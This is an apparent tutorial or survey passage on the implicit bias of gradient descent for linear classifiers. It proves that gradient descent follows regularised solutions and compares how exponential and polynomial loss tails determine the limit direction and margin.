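Ji and colleagues take B above 32/δ³ and require the direction of gradient descent to be within δ³/32 of ū. This cubic dependence on δ makes the proof very inefficient for small angles.

| Angle between w̄(B) and ū | Increase in distance, as a share of B | Length B required | Accuracy required of gradient descent's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 1.8% | 231 | 0.25° |
| 10° | 0.066% | 6,000 | 0.0095° |
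| 1° | 0.000066% | 6 million | 0.0000095° |

With an exponential tail, the length grows like ln t, so no computer could run gradient descent long enough to reach a length of 6 million. But for the two points in the plane, w̄(100) is already within 0.7° of the limit, while the proof's requirement on length could rule out only angles above 40° at B = 100.

### What the step-size conditions are for

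Ji and colleagues put two conditions on η. One is that each step lowers f by at least (η/2)‖∇f(w_t)‖², which gives line 3 of the derivation. The step limits given earlier for smooth losses and the exponential loss guarantee this decrease.

The other condition is η ≤ 1/(2f(w_0)), which keeps every step no longer than 1:

‖w_{t+1} − w_t‖² = η²‖∇f(w_t)‖² ≤ 2η(f(w_t) − f(w_{t+1})) ≤ 2ηf(w_0) ≤ 1

The proof uses f ≥ 0 here. For the logistic loss starting from zero, f(w_0) is ln 2, so η can be at most 0.72, whereas smoothness alone would allow η up to 4.

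The value 1 is chosen only for convenience. Without this condition, the same chain of inequalities still bounds every step by √(2ηf(w_0)), which is 2.4 for the logistic loss with η = 4. Any fixed bound becomes negligible relative to B as B grows, so this half of the equivalence would still hold under the decrease condition alone.

### What the theorem leaves unproved

The theorem assumes that gradient descent has a limit direction, but on some smooth convex functions it has none. Daniilidis, Salas and Tapia-García (2025), in *Determination of (unbounded) convex functions via Crandall-Pazy directions*, constructed a function f(x, y) = Φ(x) + Ψ(y) on which every gradient-flow path goes to infinity without settling on a direction. The two coordinates move at separate speeds, which alternately drop to a much lower level. Each slow period lasts long enough for the other coordinate to get far ahead,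 so the path keeps switching between lying almost along one axis and almost along the other. This function has no lower bound, so the theorem does not cover it. But gradient descent also fails to settle on a direction with the alternating loss that Ji and colleagues built, which is bounded below.

When limit directions do exist, they agree across runs, because w̄(B) does not depend on the starting point or the step size.

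The theorem gives no rate, and the distance inequality cannot supply one for all convex functions. *A qualitative difference between gradient flows of convex functions* (2023) shows that f can approach an unattained infimum arbitrarily slowly along gradient flow, even when f is a function of one variable. For any g(t) that tends to 0, there is a convex f with infimum 0 and a gradient flow on which f stays above g(t) from time 1 onwards. Rates for the direction come from knowing the loss. *A Unified Approach to Controlling Implicit Regularization via Mirror Descent* (Sun, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2023) proves a rate in powers of ln t for the exponential loss, and the proof relies on knowing how fast the weights grow. The result covers mirror descent, which generalises gradient descent to other ways of measuring distance.

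The theorem also does not place w_t near any regularised solution. Wu and colleagues used a version of the inequality summed over all steps to compare the two paths at finite times.

The one-step inequality gives a rough comparison even without a limit direction. For large B, when gradient descent from zero reaches length B, it is at most about 60° from w̄(B), because it started at distance B from w̄(B) and has not moved farther away. This bound is too weak to prove the converse, that gradient descent converges in direction to ū if the regularised solutions do. The inequality alone would still allow gradient descent to be up to 60° from ū, so Ji and colleagues had to use the form of the classification risk to prove the converse.

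## If regularised solutions settle on a direction, gradient descent follows

For the converse, Ji and colleagues used two facts that a general convex function lacks. The classification risk is an average of decreasing losses, and on separable data some direction gives every example a positive score. They proved that, for linearly separable data:

if w̄(B)/B → ū as B → ∞, then w_t/‖w_t‖ → ū as t → ∞.

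Together with the previous half, this means that if one run of gradient descent converges in direction, so does every other run whose step size meets the conditions.

The assumptions are those of the 2020 theorem for separable data, and every example has norm at most 1. The paper misprints the condition that each step lowers the risk by at least (η/2)‖∇R(w_t)‖², writing ‖R(w_t)‖² where the proof uses the gradient.

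As before, replace every x_i by y_i x_i, so that the signed score is ⟨w, x_i⟩.

### The regularised solution points along its negative gradient

At w̄(B), the weight vector and the negative gradient have the same direction:

w̄(B)/B = −∇R(w̄(B)) / ‖∇R(w̄(B))‖

Since w̄(B) has the lowest risk in the ball, no small move towards another point w′ of the ball can lower the risk, so ⟨∇R(w̄(B)), w′ − w̄(B)⟩ ≥ 0 for every such w′. This means w̄(B) minimises the linear function ⟨∇R(w̄(B)), w′⟩ over the ball. The gradient is not zero, because the risk has no minimiser, so w̄(B) lies on the boundary of the ball, in the direction opposite the gradient.

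Conversely, if the risk is convex, any vector of length B that points in the same direction as the negative gradient of the risk at that vector is w̄(B). We can therefore check a candidate without comparing it with other vectors. For the two points in the plane, the negative gradient at w̄(10) = (8.44, 5.37) is (0.00368, 0.00234), and in both vectors the first entry is 1.57 times the second. The penalised solution u_λ satisfies the same condition in the form ∇R(u_λ) = −λu_λ, so w̄(10) is also the penalised solution for λ ≈ 0.00044.

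### The limit direction has a positive margin

When B is large, w̄(B) gives every example a positive score. Its risk is then below ℓ(0)/n, and a single example with a score of 0 or less would contribute at least that much. The margin of ū therefore cannot be negative, but it could still be 0 if the margins of w̄(B)/B shrank as B grew. Ji and colleagues ruled this out by proving that, whatever the loss,

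the margin of ū is at least γ̂²/(2n).

Let s_i be the score of example i under the unit vector w̄(B)/B, and let p_i = −ℓ′(Bs_i) be the weight of that example in the gradient. Because w̄(B)/B points along the negative gradient, the length of the gradient is (1/n) Σ p_i s_i. The length of a vector is also at least its inner product with any unit vector. Taking û as that unit vector, and using the fact that û gives every example a score of at least γ̂, we get

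Σ p_i s_i ≥ γ̂ Σ p_i

So the average score, weighted by p_i, is at least the maximum margin. At w̄(10) in the two-point example, the scores are 0.422 and 0.537 and the weights are in the ratio 3.1 to 1. The weighted average is 0.450, just above γ̂ = 0.447.

If one example scores below γ̂, examples that score above γ̂ must make up the shortfall. Suppose that for every B beyond some B_0 the lowest score is at most ε = γ̂²/(2n). The lowest-scoring example then falls short of γ̂ by at least γ̂/2. Its weight is at least −ℓ′(Bε), because the slope of a convex decreasing loss never gets steeper as the score rises. An example above γ̂ exceeds it by at most 1, since no example is longer than 1, and has a weight of at most −ℓ′(Bγ̂). There are at most n such examples, so

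n · (−ℓ′(Bγ̂)) ≥ (γ̂/2) · (−ℓ′(Bε))

Now let K = 2n/γ̂ and z = Bε. Then Bγ̂ = Kz, and the inequality becomes

−ℓ′(Kz) ≥ −ℓ′(z)/K for every z ≥ B_0 ε

This condition leads to a contradiction. Starting from a = B_0 ε, we can divide the scores into the intervals from a to Ka, from Ka to K²a, and so on. Each interval is K times as long as the one before, and at matching points its slope is at least 1/K as steep, so the loss falls by at least as much on each interval as on the previous one. It falls by a positive amount on the first interval because it is strictly decreasing. The total fall, the integral of −ℓ′ from a to infinity, is therefore infinite. But a loss that decreases to 0 can fall by only ℓ(a) from a onwards, so the bound holds.

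A loss with a slope of exactly 1/z satisfies the condition with equality, but it falls like −ln z and so has no lower bound. The exponential loss in the two-point example, where K is 8.9, violates the condition at z = 1, where the left side is 0.00013 and the right side is 0.041.

Because the limit exists, if the margin of ū were below ε, the margin of w̄(B)/B would be below ε for every sufficiently large B. Without a limit, the argument shows only that the margin exceeds ε at some arbitrarily large values of B.

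The bound can be very loose for a particular loss. For the two points, it guarantees a margin of only 0.05, while the exponential loss gives 0.447. But its dependence on n is close to the best possible for a bound that covers all losses. For losses that shrink like z^(−b), Ji and colleagues constructed data with a fixed γ̂ on which the margin of ū shrinks like n^(−1/(b+1)), which is nearly 1/n when b is small.

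### A slightly longer vector along ū does as well as any other

Let γ̄ be the margin of ū. For every α > 0 there is a length ρ(α) such that, for every w longer than ρ(α),

R((1 + α)‖w‖ū) ≤ R(w)

With α = 0.01, a vector along ū needs at most 1% more length to match the risk of any long vector w.

To prove it, let B = ‖w‖. Since w̄(B) has a risk no higher than that of w, it is enough to compare (1 + α)Bū with w̄(B). The directions of the regularised solutions converge to ū, so beyond some length w̄(B) is within αγ̄B of Bū. For every example,

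⟨w̄(B), x_i⟩ ≤ ⟨Bū, x_i⟩ + αγ̄B ≤ (1 + α)⟨Bū, x_i⟩

The first inequality holds because x_i has length at most 1, and the second because ū gives every example a score of at least γ̄. So (1 + α)Bū gives every example at least as high a score as w̄(B) does, and because the loss is decreasing, its risk is no higher.

This step requires the positive margin. If ū gave some example a score of 0, lengthening ū would leave that score at 0, while w̄(B) could give the example a positive score.

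The extra length is also needed. In the two-point example with the exponential loss, the risk at 100û is 21% higher than at w̄(100), while the risk at 101û is 23% lower.

This comparison can fail for other convex functions. The function f(a, b) = e^(−a) + (b − 3)² from the previous section has the limit direction (1, 0), but f tends to 9 along that direction, while its infimum is 0. Every multiple of (1, 0) therefore gives a higher value of f than (a, 3) does when a is large. Gradient descent on f still converges in direction to (1, 0), so the conclusion still holds even though this proof doesn't work. The same difficulty arises when the training data are only partly separable, and Ji and colleagues needed a modified comparison for that case.

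### From lower risk to motion along ū

Under gradient flow the velocity of w is −∇R(w). The length of w goes to infinity, so after some time t_0 it stays above ρ(α). From then on, the vector v = (1 + α)‖w‖ū has a risk no higher than that of w. Convexity puts the risk at v on or above the tangent at w:

R(v) ≥ R(w) + ⟨∇R(w), v − w⟩

Since R(v) ≤ R(w), the inner product cannot be positive. The velocity therefore satisfies ⟨dw/dt, v − w⟩ ≥ 0, so the flow never moves away from v. Substituting v and dividing by (1 + α)‖w‖ gives

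⟨dw/dt, ū⟩ ≥ (1/(1 + α)) ⟨dw/dt, w/‖w‖⟩ = (1/(1 + α)) · d‖w‖/dt

The left side is the speed of w along ū, and d‖w‖/dt is the rate at which w gets longer. So nearly all the growth in length must come from motion along ū. For the two points, at time 1, gradient flow from zero moves along û at 0.87 times the rate at which its length grows. At time 10 the two rates are almost equal, and at time 1,000 the speed along û is about 0.6% higher.

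Integrating from t_0 to a later time T gives

⟨w_T − w_{t_0}, ū⟩ ≥ (‖w_T‖ − ‖w_{t_0}‖)/(1 + α)

We divide by ‖w_T‖ and let T go to infinity. The terms with w_{t_0} vanish, so the cosine of the angle between w_T and ū is at least 1/(1 + α), up to an error that tends to 0. Since α can be as small as we like, the cosine tends to 1, and the direction of w converges to ū.

Novikoff's 1962 proof that the perceptron converges also compares growth along a fixed direction with growth in length, and Ji and colleagues call their argument perceptron-style.

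The inequality gives little information about how fast the direction converges. A cosine of 1/(1 + α) corresponds to an angle of about √(2α) radians, so α = 0.01 allows an angle of about 8°. To guarantee 1°, α must be at most about 0.00015. With that α, the proof of the risk comparison needs weights of length about 18,000 in the two-point example, although gradient flow is within 1° of û at a length of about 70.

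Sun and colleagues, who extended the converse from gradient descent to a family of mirror descent methods, express the same idea with a moving target, because no fixed vector works for the whole run. At each step they choose a target on the ray along ū that is slightly longer than the current iterate and whose risk is no higher than that of the next iterate. The step cannot increase the distance to that target, and they then account for the effect of moving the target outwards. The terms that depend on the starting point vanish when divided by the growing length of the weights. In least squares the weights stay bounded, so those terms remain and the starting point affects the solution.

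### The correction for discrete steps

A step of gradient descent is a straight jump, so its length can exceed the change in ‖w‖ that the flow argument counts. The risk comparison and convexity still give

⟨w_{t+1} − w_t, ū⟩ ≥ ⟨w_{t+1} − w_t, w_t⟩ / ((1 + α)‖w_t‖)

Expanding the square of ‖w_{t+1}‖ turns the inner product on the right into

½‖w_{t+1}‖² − ½‖w_t‖² − ½‖w_{t+1} − w_t‖²

The first two terms, divided by ‖w_t‖, come to at least ‖w_{t+1}‖ − ‖w_t‖, which is the growth in length that the flow argument used. The last term is the correction. Once ‖w_t‖ is at least 1, its cost is at most

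½‖w_{t+1} − w_t‖² = ½η²‖∇R(w_t)‖² ≤ η(R(w_t) − R(w_{t+1}))

by the condition on the step size. Over all steps after t_0, these differences add up to at most ηR(w_{t_0}), because each R(w_{t+1}) cancels with the next term. The sum gives

⟨w_t − w_{t_0}, ū⟩ ≥ (‖w_t‖ − ‖w_{t_0}‖)/(1 + α) − ηR(w_{t_0})

If η is at most 1/(2R(w_0)), the corrections over all steps sum to at most ½, so their total divided by ‖w_t‖ goes to zero.

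The theorem includes that cap on η, but the proof of this half doesn't need it, because ηR(w_{t_0}) is finite anyway. The proof relies on the requirement that each step lowers the risk by enough. This makes the corrections summable and, through the distance inequality, sends ‖w_t‖ to infinity.

### What the assumptions on the loss and the data rule out

The proof uses convexity in three places. In the margin bound, convexity ensures that −ℓ′ does not increase. In the bound on motion, it ensures that the risk lies above its tangent. The distance inequality also depends on it.

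The margin bound requires a loss that is bounded below. Suppose the loss is ℓ(z) = −z, which is convex and strictly decreasing but unbounded below, and the flipped examples are three copies of (0, 1) and one of (0.8, −0.6). The data are separable, since the vector (2, 1) gives every example a score of 1. But the risk is linear in w, so both the regularised solutions and gradient descent go in the direction of the average example, (0.32, 0.95), which misclassifies the last example with a score of −0.32.

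The loss must also be strictly decreasing. The hinge loss max(0, 1 − z) equals 0 for every score of at least 1, so on separable data the risk reaches its minimum at finite weights. Many weight vectors reach that minimum, so w̄(B) is not unique once B is large enough.

Separability makes γ̂ positive, which the risk comparison requires. If γ̂ were 0 or negative, the inequality Σ p_i s_i ≥ γ̂ Σ p_i would not usefully limit the low scores.

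### From a trajectory to a family of optimisation problems

Because of the equivalence, a proof can analyse w̄(B) instead of the path of gradient descent, and it no longer needs the growth rate guessed in the direct analysis. To show that gradient descent converges to some direction u, it is enough to show that a long vector pointing elsewhere has a higher risk than some vector of the same length pointing close to u. For a loss with an exponential tail, the proof takes a few lines.

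The direction also becomes easier to compute. For the two points, we can find w̄(1,000,000) by solving one equation in one unknown, and its direction is within a ten-thousandth of a degree of û. Gradient descent with a fixed step would need about 10^194,000 steps to reach a length of 1,000,000.

Later work has used the same sequence of steps outside binary classification. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) studies a simplified language model in which a weight matrix W multiplies a fixed vector for each context, and a softmax turns the result into probabilities for the next token. Different tokens can follow the same context in the training data, so the loss cannot fall below the entropy of the data. No finite W reaches that bound, because a softmax gives a positive probability even to tokens that never follow the context.

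The analysis starts with the regularised solutions, which split into two parts under conditions that hold when the context vectors are linearly independent and have more dimensions than there are distinct contexts. One part is finite and reproduces the observed proportions among the tokens that follow each context. The other grows without limit in the direction that separates those tokens from all the others by the largest margin. The proof compares the regularised solution with an explicit matrix of the same length whose loss is exponentially close to the entropy, and shows that a solution in any other direction would have a higher loss. A longer proof, built on a similar comparison, then shows that gradient descent has the same limit direction and finite part. The 2020 theorem could not supply this result directly, because it covers only two classes and one label per example.

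*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) calls the regularisation path "analytically more accessible" and studies it for a model that also learns the context vectors. That model is nonlinear, and its risk is not convex in all the weights together, so the tangent inequality in the bound on motion no longer holds. The proof for linear classifiers therefore does not show that gradient descent on such a model follows the path.

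## How the tail of the loss decides the direction

Because of the equivalence, we can find the direction of gradient descent by comparing risks at a fixed length B. We again replace x_i with y_i x_i so that every label is +1, and let s_i be the score of example i under a unit vector u. The risk at Bu is the average of ℓ(Bs_i). If u separates the data, every Bs_i goes to infinity with B, so when B is large, only the tail of the loss affects which direction has the lowest risk.

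### Exponential tails lead to û

Suppose the ratio of ℓ(z) to ae^(−cz) tends to 1 as z grows, for some positive a and c. The exponential and logistic losses both satisfy this with a = c = 1. Ji and colleagues proved that w̄(B)/B then converges to û, by comparing the risks of w̄(B) and Bû.

Every example scores at least γ̂ under û, so R(Bû) ≤ ℓ(Bγ̂).

Let u be the direction of w̄(B), θ the angle between u and û, and m the lowest score u gives any example. Since ŵ = û/γ̂ is a combination Σ α_i x_i with non-negative coefficients that add up to 1/γ̂², ⟨u, ŵ⟩ is at least m/γ̂². But ⟨u, ŵ⟩ also equals (cos θ)/γ̂, so m is at most γ̂ cos θ. The example with the lowest score therefore contributes at least ℓ(Bγ̂ cos θ)/n to the risk of w̄(B).

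Since w̄(B) has the lowest risk in the ball, its risk is no higher than that of Bû. Therefore

ℓ(Bγ̂ cos θ) ≤ n ℓ(Bγ̂)

For the exponential loss this simplifies to

1 − cos θ ≤ ln n / (Bγ̂)

so θ goes to 0 as B grows. For any other loss with an exponential tail, the ratio of ℓ(Bγ̂ cos θ) to ℓ(Bγ̂) grows like e^(cBγ̂(1 − cos θ)), which exceeds n for large B unless θ goes to 0. Ji and colleagues obtained the smaller margin from the uniqueness of û instead of the cosine, but the rest of the argument is theirs.

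The explicit bound is loose. For the two points in the plane, it allows an angle of 10° at B = 100, while the actual angle is 0.7°.

The equivalence implies that gradient descent also converges in direction to û. The proof needs no separate argument for the exceptional data sets, in which an example has the lowest score but a coefficient of 0. It doesn't give a training time, because B is a length and the argument doesn't involve the number of steps.

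### A ratio test for the tail

The proof uses the exponential tail only to make the ratio of the two losses exceed n. It therefore works for any loss that satisfies

ℓ((1 − ε)t)/ℓ(t) → ∞ as t → ∞, for every ε between 0 and 1

Rosset, Zhu and Hastie, in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, proved that under this condition the penalised solutions approach the maximum margin as the penalty goes to zero. Their proof also covers penalties on other norms of the weights, with the margin defined to match each norm.

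The table applies the test to 100 training examples, with ε = 0.1. Once the ratio exceeds 100, w̄(B) must be within 26° of û, because cos 26° is about 0.9.

| Loss for large z | ℓ(0.9t)/ℓ(t) | Value of Bγ̂ at which the ratio reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|
| e^(−z²) | e^(0.19t²) | 4.9 |
| e^(−z) | e^(0.1t) | 46 |
| e^(−√z) | e^(0.051√t) | 8,050 |
| z^(−ln z) | about t^0.21 | 3.3 billion |
| 1/z | 1.11 | never |

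The lengths in the last column do not convert directly into training times, because the weights grow faster when the tail is heavier. The loss z^(−ln z), which shrinks faster than any fixed power of z, passes the test, but only at enormous lengths. Every fixed power z^(−b) fails, because its ratio is (1 − ε)^(−b) at every t.

If the loss is convex and passes the ratio test, the equivalence implies that gradient descent with a suitable step also converges to û on every separable data set. This result does not need the convergence assumptions in the theorem of Nacson and colleagues for super-polynomial tails.

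The test also covers losses that the direct analysis excludes. Nacson and colleagues showed that their conditions on the tail imply the ratio condition, and left open whether the reverse is true. It is not, as the following loss shows:

−ℓ′(u) = exp(−u − sin u)

This loss is convex, because the derivative of u + sin u is 1 + cos u, which is never negative. Its slope is e^(−u) times a factor that oscillates between 1/e and e. The tight exponential tail condition of Soudry and colleagues and the non-oscillation condition of Nacson and colleagues both rule out this oscillation. Nacson and colleagues' informal expansion for the weights also breaks down, because its term of size 1/f′(g) becomes infinite each time g, the growth of the weights, passes an odd multiple of π. The result that Ji and colleagues proved for exponential tails does not apply either, because the ratio of ℓ(z) to e^(−z) keeps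 oscillating.

Such oscillations do not affect the ratio test. Since ℓ(z) lies between e^(−z)/e and e · e^(−z), the ratio ℓ((1 − ε)t)/ℓ(t) is at least e^(εt − 2), which goes to infinity with t. The regularised solutions therefore converge to û, and so does gradient descent if the step is small enough.

Rosset and colleagues also stated a version of the condition for losses that reach 0 at a finite score T, in which t approaches T instead of infinity. The hinge loss satisfies it with T = 1, so the penalised solutions go to û as the penalty vanishes. Gradient descent without a penalty generally doesn't go to û, because the risk has finite minimisers and the equivalence theorem doesn't apply.

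Rosset and colleagues conjectured that, for convex losses that decrease to 0, the ratio condition is necessary as well as sufficient for reaching û on all separable data. They did not prove it, but they gave 1/z as an example of a loss that does not always lead to the maximum margin.

### Polynomial tails use every example

Let ℓ(z) = z^(−b) for z ≥ 1, with b > 0. If a unit vector u separates the data and B is large enough for every score to exceed 1, then

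R(Bu) = B^(−b) · (1/n) Σ s_i^(−b)

The length enters only as a common factor, so it does not affect which direction has the lowest risk. Once B is large, the risk of w̄(B) is below ℓ(1)/n, which forces every score above 1. From then on, w̄(B) is exactly Bū, where

ū = the unit vector that minimises Σ s_i^(−b) among those that give every example a positive score.

The regularisation path becomes a straight ray. With the exponential loss, in contrast, the direction of w̄(B) can keep turning as B grows.

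E and Wojtowytsch (2020), in *A Priori Estimates for Classification Problems Using Neural Networks*, derived the same kind of criterion for general classes of functions, including very wide networks with one hidden layer. They wrote it as a power mean. Minimising Σ s_i^(−b) is the same as maximising

((1/n) Σ s_i^(−b))^(−1/b)

For the loss 1/z, this is the harmonic mean of the scores. As b goes to infinity, it tends to the lowest score, which is the margin.

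The limit also exists for losses that only approach a power law, such as (1 + z)^(−b). Suppose ℓ(z)/(cz^(−b)) tends to 1 for some positive c, and let the scaled risk be the risk multiplied by B^b. The scaled risk at Bū tends to (c/n) Σ s_i^(−b), where the s_i are the scores under ū, and the scaled risk at w̄(B) is no larger than at Bū. Now suppose the direction of w̄(B) comes arbitrarily close to some other unit vector u for arbitrarily large B. If u separates the data, the scaled risk at w̄(B) approaches the same expression with the scores under u, which is larger. If u gives some example a score of 0 or less, the scaled risk goes to infinity. Both cases contradict the definition of w̄(B), so its direction converges to ū. Ji and colleagues proved this by comparing gradients instead of risks.

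Their paper uses b for two different exponents. In Proposition 11, which proves that the limit exists, b is the exponent of the slope −ℓ′ and must exceed 1 for the loss to decrease to 0. In Proposition 12, which concerns the margin, b is the exponent of the loss. The loss 1/z therefore has b = 2 in Proposition 11 and b = 1 in Proposition 12. In this section, b is always the exponent of the loss.

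At ū, the weight vector points along the negative gradient, so ū is proportional to Σ s_i^(−(b+1)) x_i. An example with twice the score of another has 1/2^(b+1) times the weight in this sum, whatever the vector's length. For the loss 1/z, it has a quarter of the weight.

For the two points in the plane, solving the minimisation exactly gives a ratio of 2^(b/(b+2)) between the two weights. As b grows, this ratio tends to 2, the ratio for û.

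| Loss for large z | Limit direction | Margin | Angle to û |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/z | (0.78, 0.62) | 0.392 | 11.9° |
| 1/z² | (0.82, 0.58) | 0.408 | 8.7° |
| 1/z^10 | (0.87, 0.49) | 0.436 | 2.7° |
| e^(−z) | (0.89, 0.45) | 0.447 | 0° |

Duplicating an example changes the limit direction for a polynomial tail but not for an exponential tail, whose limit is the maximum-margin direction and so depends only on which points the data contain. If the training set contains the second point twice, the limit direction for 1/z becomes (0.71, 0.71), with a margin of 0.354. With 100 copies, the margin is 0.131.

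Ji and colleagues illustrated the effect with a plot for one cloud of negative examples and two clouds of positive ones. They ran gradient descent and traced the regularisation path for e^(−z), (1 + z)^(−1) and (1 + z)^(−2), extending the last two losses to negative scores with a quadratic. Close to the origin the curves show no clear pattern. Farther out, the two paths for each loss head in the same direction, but only the exponential loss's paths head in the maximum-margin direction. One of the positive clouds shifts the other two pairs of paths away from the maximum-margin direction.

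### How fast the weights grow

The minimisation problem also gives the speed of training, which the direct analysis could not supply for polynomial tails. Write w = gū and let S = Σ s_i^(−b), with the scores under ū. The gradient at w lies along ū, and its length is the average of −ℓ′(gs_i)s_i. Under gradient flow, the length therefore grows at the rate

dg/dt = (b/n) S g^(−(b+1))

which gives

g(t) ≈ (b(b + 2)St/n)^(1/(b+2))

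Other starting points lead to the same growth, because the theorem guarantees that the direction tends to ū. For gradient descent with a small step η, ηt replaces t. The length grows like t^(1/(b+2)), compared with ln t for the exponential loss, and the risk falls like t^(−b/(b+2)), which is slower than the exponential loss's 1/t.

For the two points, the length at time 10^6 is about 184 for the loss 1/z and 77 for 1/z², compared with 27 for the exponential loss. A faster growth rate doesn't always mean longer weights at a given time. For 1/z^10 the length grows like t^(1/12), which is eventually faster than for the exponential loss, but at time 10^6 it is only about 9.

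The direction can also settle much sooner than with an exponential tail. Start gradient flow for the loss 1/z at (2, 1), where both points have a score of 1. The exact solution is

w(t) = ((8 + 3t)^(1/3), (1 + 1.5t)^(1/3))

The flow starts exactly in the maximum-margin direction and turns away from it. By time 1,000 it is within 0.02° of its own limit, whereas gradient descent on the exponential loss is still 1.2° from û after 10^12 steps. The faster convergence doesn't produce a better margin here, since the exponential loss reaches a margin of 0.421 after 1,000 steps and the limit for 1/z has a margin of only 0.392.

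### One example against many copies of another

The difference between the two margins can be much larger. Ji and colleagues built a data set from n − 1 copies of the point (0.1, 0.1) and a single point (0.6, −0.8), all with the label +1. The maximum-margin direction is proportional to (9, 5) regardless of the number of copies, and it gives both points a score of 1.4/√106, or about 0.136.

For the loss 1/z, the limit direction minimises (n − 1)/m + 1/s, where m is the score of the copies and s is the score of the single point. With n = 101, the direction û gives a total of 743, while the minimum is 737, at m = 0.138 and s = 0.078. Compared with û, the copies' score is only 1.5% higher and the single point's is 42% lower, but the total is smaller because there are a hundred copies.

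| Number of examples n | Margin for 1/z | Margin for 1/z⁴ | Margin for e^(−z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.135 | 0.136 | 0.136 |
| 101 | 0.078 | 0.107 | 0.136 |
| 10,001 | 0.0096 | 0.046 | 0.136 |

At n = 27 the polynomial losses do almost as well as the exponential loss, by coincidence. Every example has the same score under û, so any loss weights them all equally at û. The sum of the examples points along û when there are 25.5 copies for every single point, which is close to the 26 copies at n = 27.

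As n grows, ū approaches the direction (0.8, 0.6), under which the copies score 0.14 and the single point scores 0. A small turn from there towards the single point raises its score by the angle of the turn (in radians) and lowers the score of each copy by 0.02 times that angle. At the minimum these effects on the risk cancel, so

s^(−(b+1)) ≈ 0.02(n − 1) · 0.14^(−(b+1))

which gives

s ≈ 0.14 · (50/(n − 1))^(1/(b+1))

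The margin therefore shrinks like n^(−1/(b+1)). For 1/z and n = 10,001, the approximation gives 0.0099, close to the exact 0.0096. b must be large to keep the margin from shrinking much over a large range of n.

No data set with a fixed γ̂ can make the margin shrink faster than this in n. With a power-law slope, the comparison of example weights that proved the margin of ū positive gives a margin of at least γ̂/2 or at least

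γ̂ · (γ̂/(2n))^(1/(b+1))

In the example with 1/z and n = 10,001, this guarantees only 0.00035, so the constant is far from exact, although the power of n is right.

Ji and colleagues used the contrast to justify exponential tails, but added that poor margins do not fully explain why practitioners avoid polynomial tails. The margin depends only on the lowest score, which in this data set comes from one example out of 10,001.

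### Most examples keep a larger margin

The minimisation problem limits how many examples can have low scores under ū. Since ū has the smallest sum and û gives every example a score of at least γ̂,

Σ s_i^(−b) ≤ n γ̂^(−b)

where the s_i are the scores under ū. Each example that scores below γ̂p^(1/b) contributes more than γ̂^(−b)/p to the left side, so fewer than pn examples can do so. At least a share 1 − p of the examples therefore has a score of γ̂p^(1/b) or more, and this bound doesn't depend on n.

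Shamir (2020), in *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data*, proved a similar bound that holds during training as well as in the limit. Suppose ℓ(z) = z^(−b) for z ≥ 1 and gradient descent starts at zero with a step of at most 1/β. If the current risk is ε, then for any p between ε and 1, at least a share 1 − p of the examples has a score above

(γ̂/2) · p^(1/b)

under the normalised weights.

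The proof bounds the length of w_t and the share of examples with high loss. The vector (ε^(−1/b)/γ̂)û gives every example a score of at least ε^(−1/b), so its risk is at most ε. By the distance inequality, w_t is no farther from this vector than the starting point was, so the length of w_t is at most twice ε^(−1/b)/γ̂. Since the average loss at w_t is ε, at most a share p of the examples has a loss of ε/p or more. The others score above ε^(−1/b)p^(1/b). Dividing this score by the largest possible length of w_t cancels ε and gives the bound.

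For the loss 1/z, Shamir's bound guarantees that 90% of the examples score above 5% of γ̂. For 1/z⁴, the threshold is 28% of γ̂. The guarantee for 1/z is weak, but it does not depend on the number of examples n, while the lowest score can shrink like 1/√n.

With p just below 1/n, the bound covers all the examples and becomes (γ̂/2)n^(−1/b). This is weaker than the n^(−1/(b+1)) factor of Ji and colleagues, so Shamir's result is more useful for the bulk of the examples than for the worst one. In the data set with 10,000 copies and one other point, the copies score 0.140 under ū, slightly more than the 0.136 they would score under û.

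## Why most losses give no formula for the limit

With an exponential tail the limit direction is û, and with a power-law tail it is the unit vector that minimises Σ s_i^(−b). Neither result gives the position of gradient descent after t steps, whereas for least squares we can write down both that position and the limit.

| Loss | Position after t steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | explicit formula | explicit formula |
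| Exponential tail | no general formula | direction from a quadratic program |
| Power-law tail | no general formula | direction from a convex program |
| Other tails | no general formula | may not exist |

### Least squares has a formula for every step

Let X be the matrix whose rows are the n examples, and y the vector of targets. Least squares minimises ‖y − Xw‖²/(2n). The singular value decomposition of X gives perpendicular unit vectors v_j, each with a singular value σ_j. Let κ_j = σ_j²/n, and let c_j be the component along v_j of the shortest least-squares solution.

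Along v_j, the gradient at w is κ_j times the gap between the component of w and c_j. Each step of gradient descent therefore multiplies that gap by 1 − ηκ_j. After k steps from zero, the component is

(1 − (1 − ηκ_j)^k) c_j

For gradient flow at time t it is (1 − e^(−κ_j t)) c_j. Ridge regression, which adds the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to least squares, gives

κ_j/(κ_j + λ) · c_j

*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) compares the two methods in this form. Both shrink every component towards zero, and shrink it most in the directions where the data vary least.

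Suppose we flip the second of the two points in the plane to (0, 1) and fit a target of 1 to each point. Then κ is 0.125 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second, and the exact solution is (2, 1). Gradient flow reaches (1.26, 0.98) at time 8, while ridge regression with λ = 1/8 gives (1.00, 0.80). No single λ reproduces the gradient-flow point, because the first weight would need λ = 0.073 and the second λ = 0.0093.

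The match is exact if each direction has its own penalty. Ali and colleagues proved that gradient flow at time t solves least squares with the penalty κ_j/(e^(κ_j t) − 1) on the component along v_j. The same holds for gradient descent after k steps if η is below 1/κ_j for every j, with (1 − ηκ_j)^(−k) in place of e^(κ_j t). So every iterate for least squares is a regularised solution, although the penalty changes from step to step.

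### The Hessian of a classification loss changes along the path

These formulas depend on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. For least squares it is XᵀX/n at every w, so every step acts along the same axes v_j and k steps amount to a kth power. For a classification loss, with every x_i again standing for y_i x_i, the Hessian is

(1/n) Σ ℓ″(z_i) x_i x_iᵀ

The factors ℓ″(z_i) depend on the scores, which change at every step. The Hessian's eigenvectors generally change too, so no fixed set of axes separates the problem into independent components.

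For the two points and the exponential loss, the Hessian at w = 0 has entries 0.125 and 0.5, as in least squares. Along gradient flow from zero, the entries are 0.125/(1 + t/8) and 0.5/(1 + t/2). By time 1,000 both are about 0.001, so a quadratic approximation made at the start no longer describes the loss.

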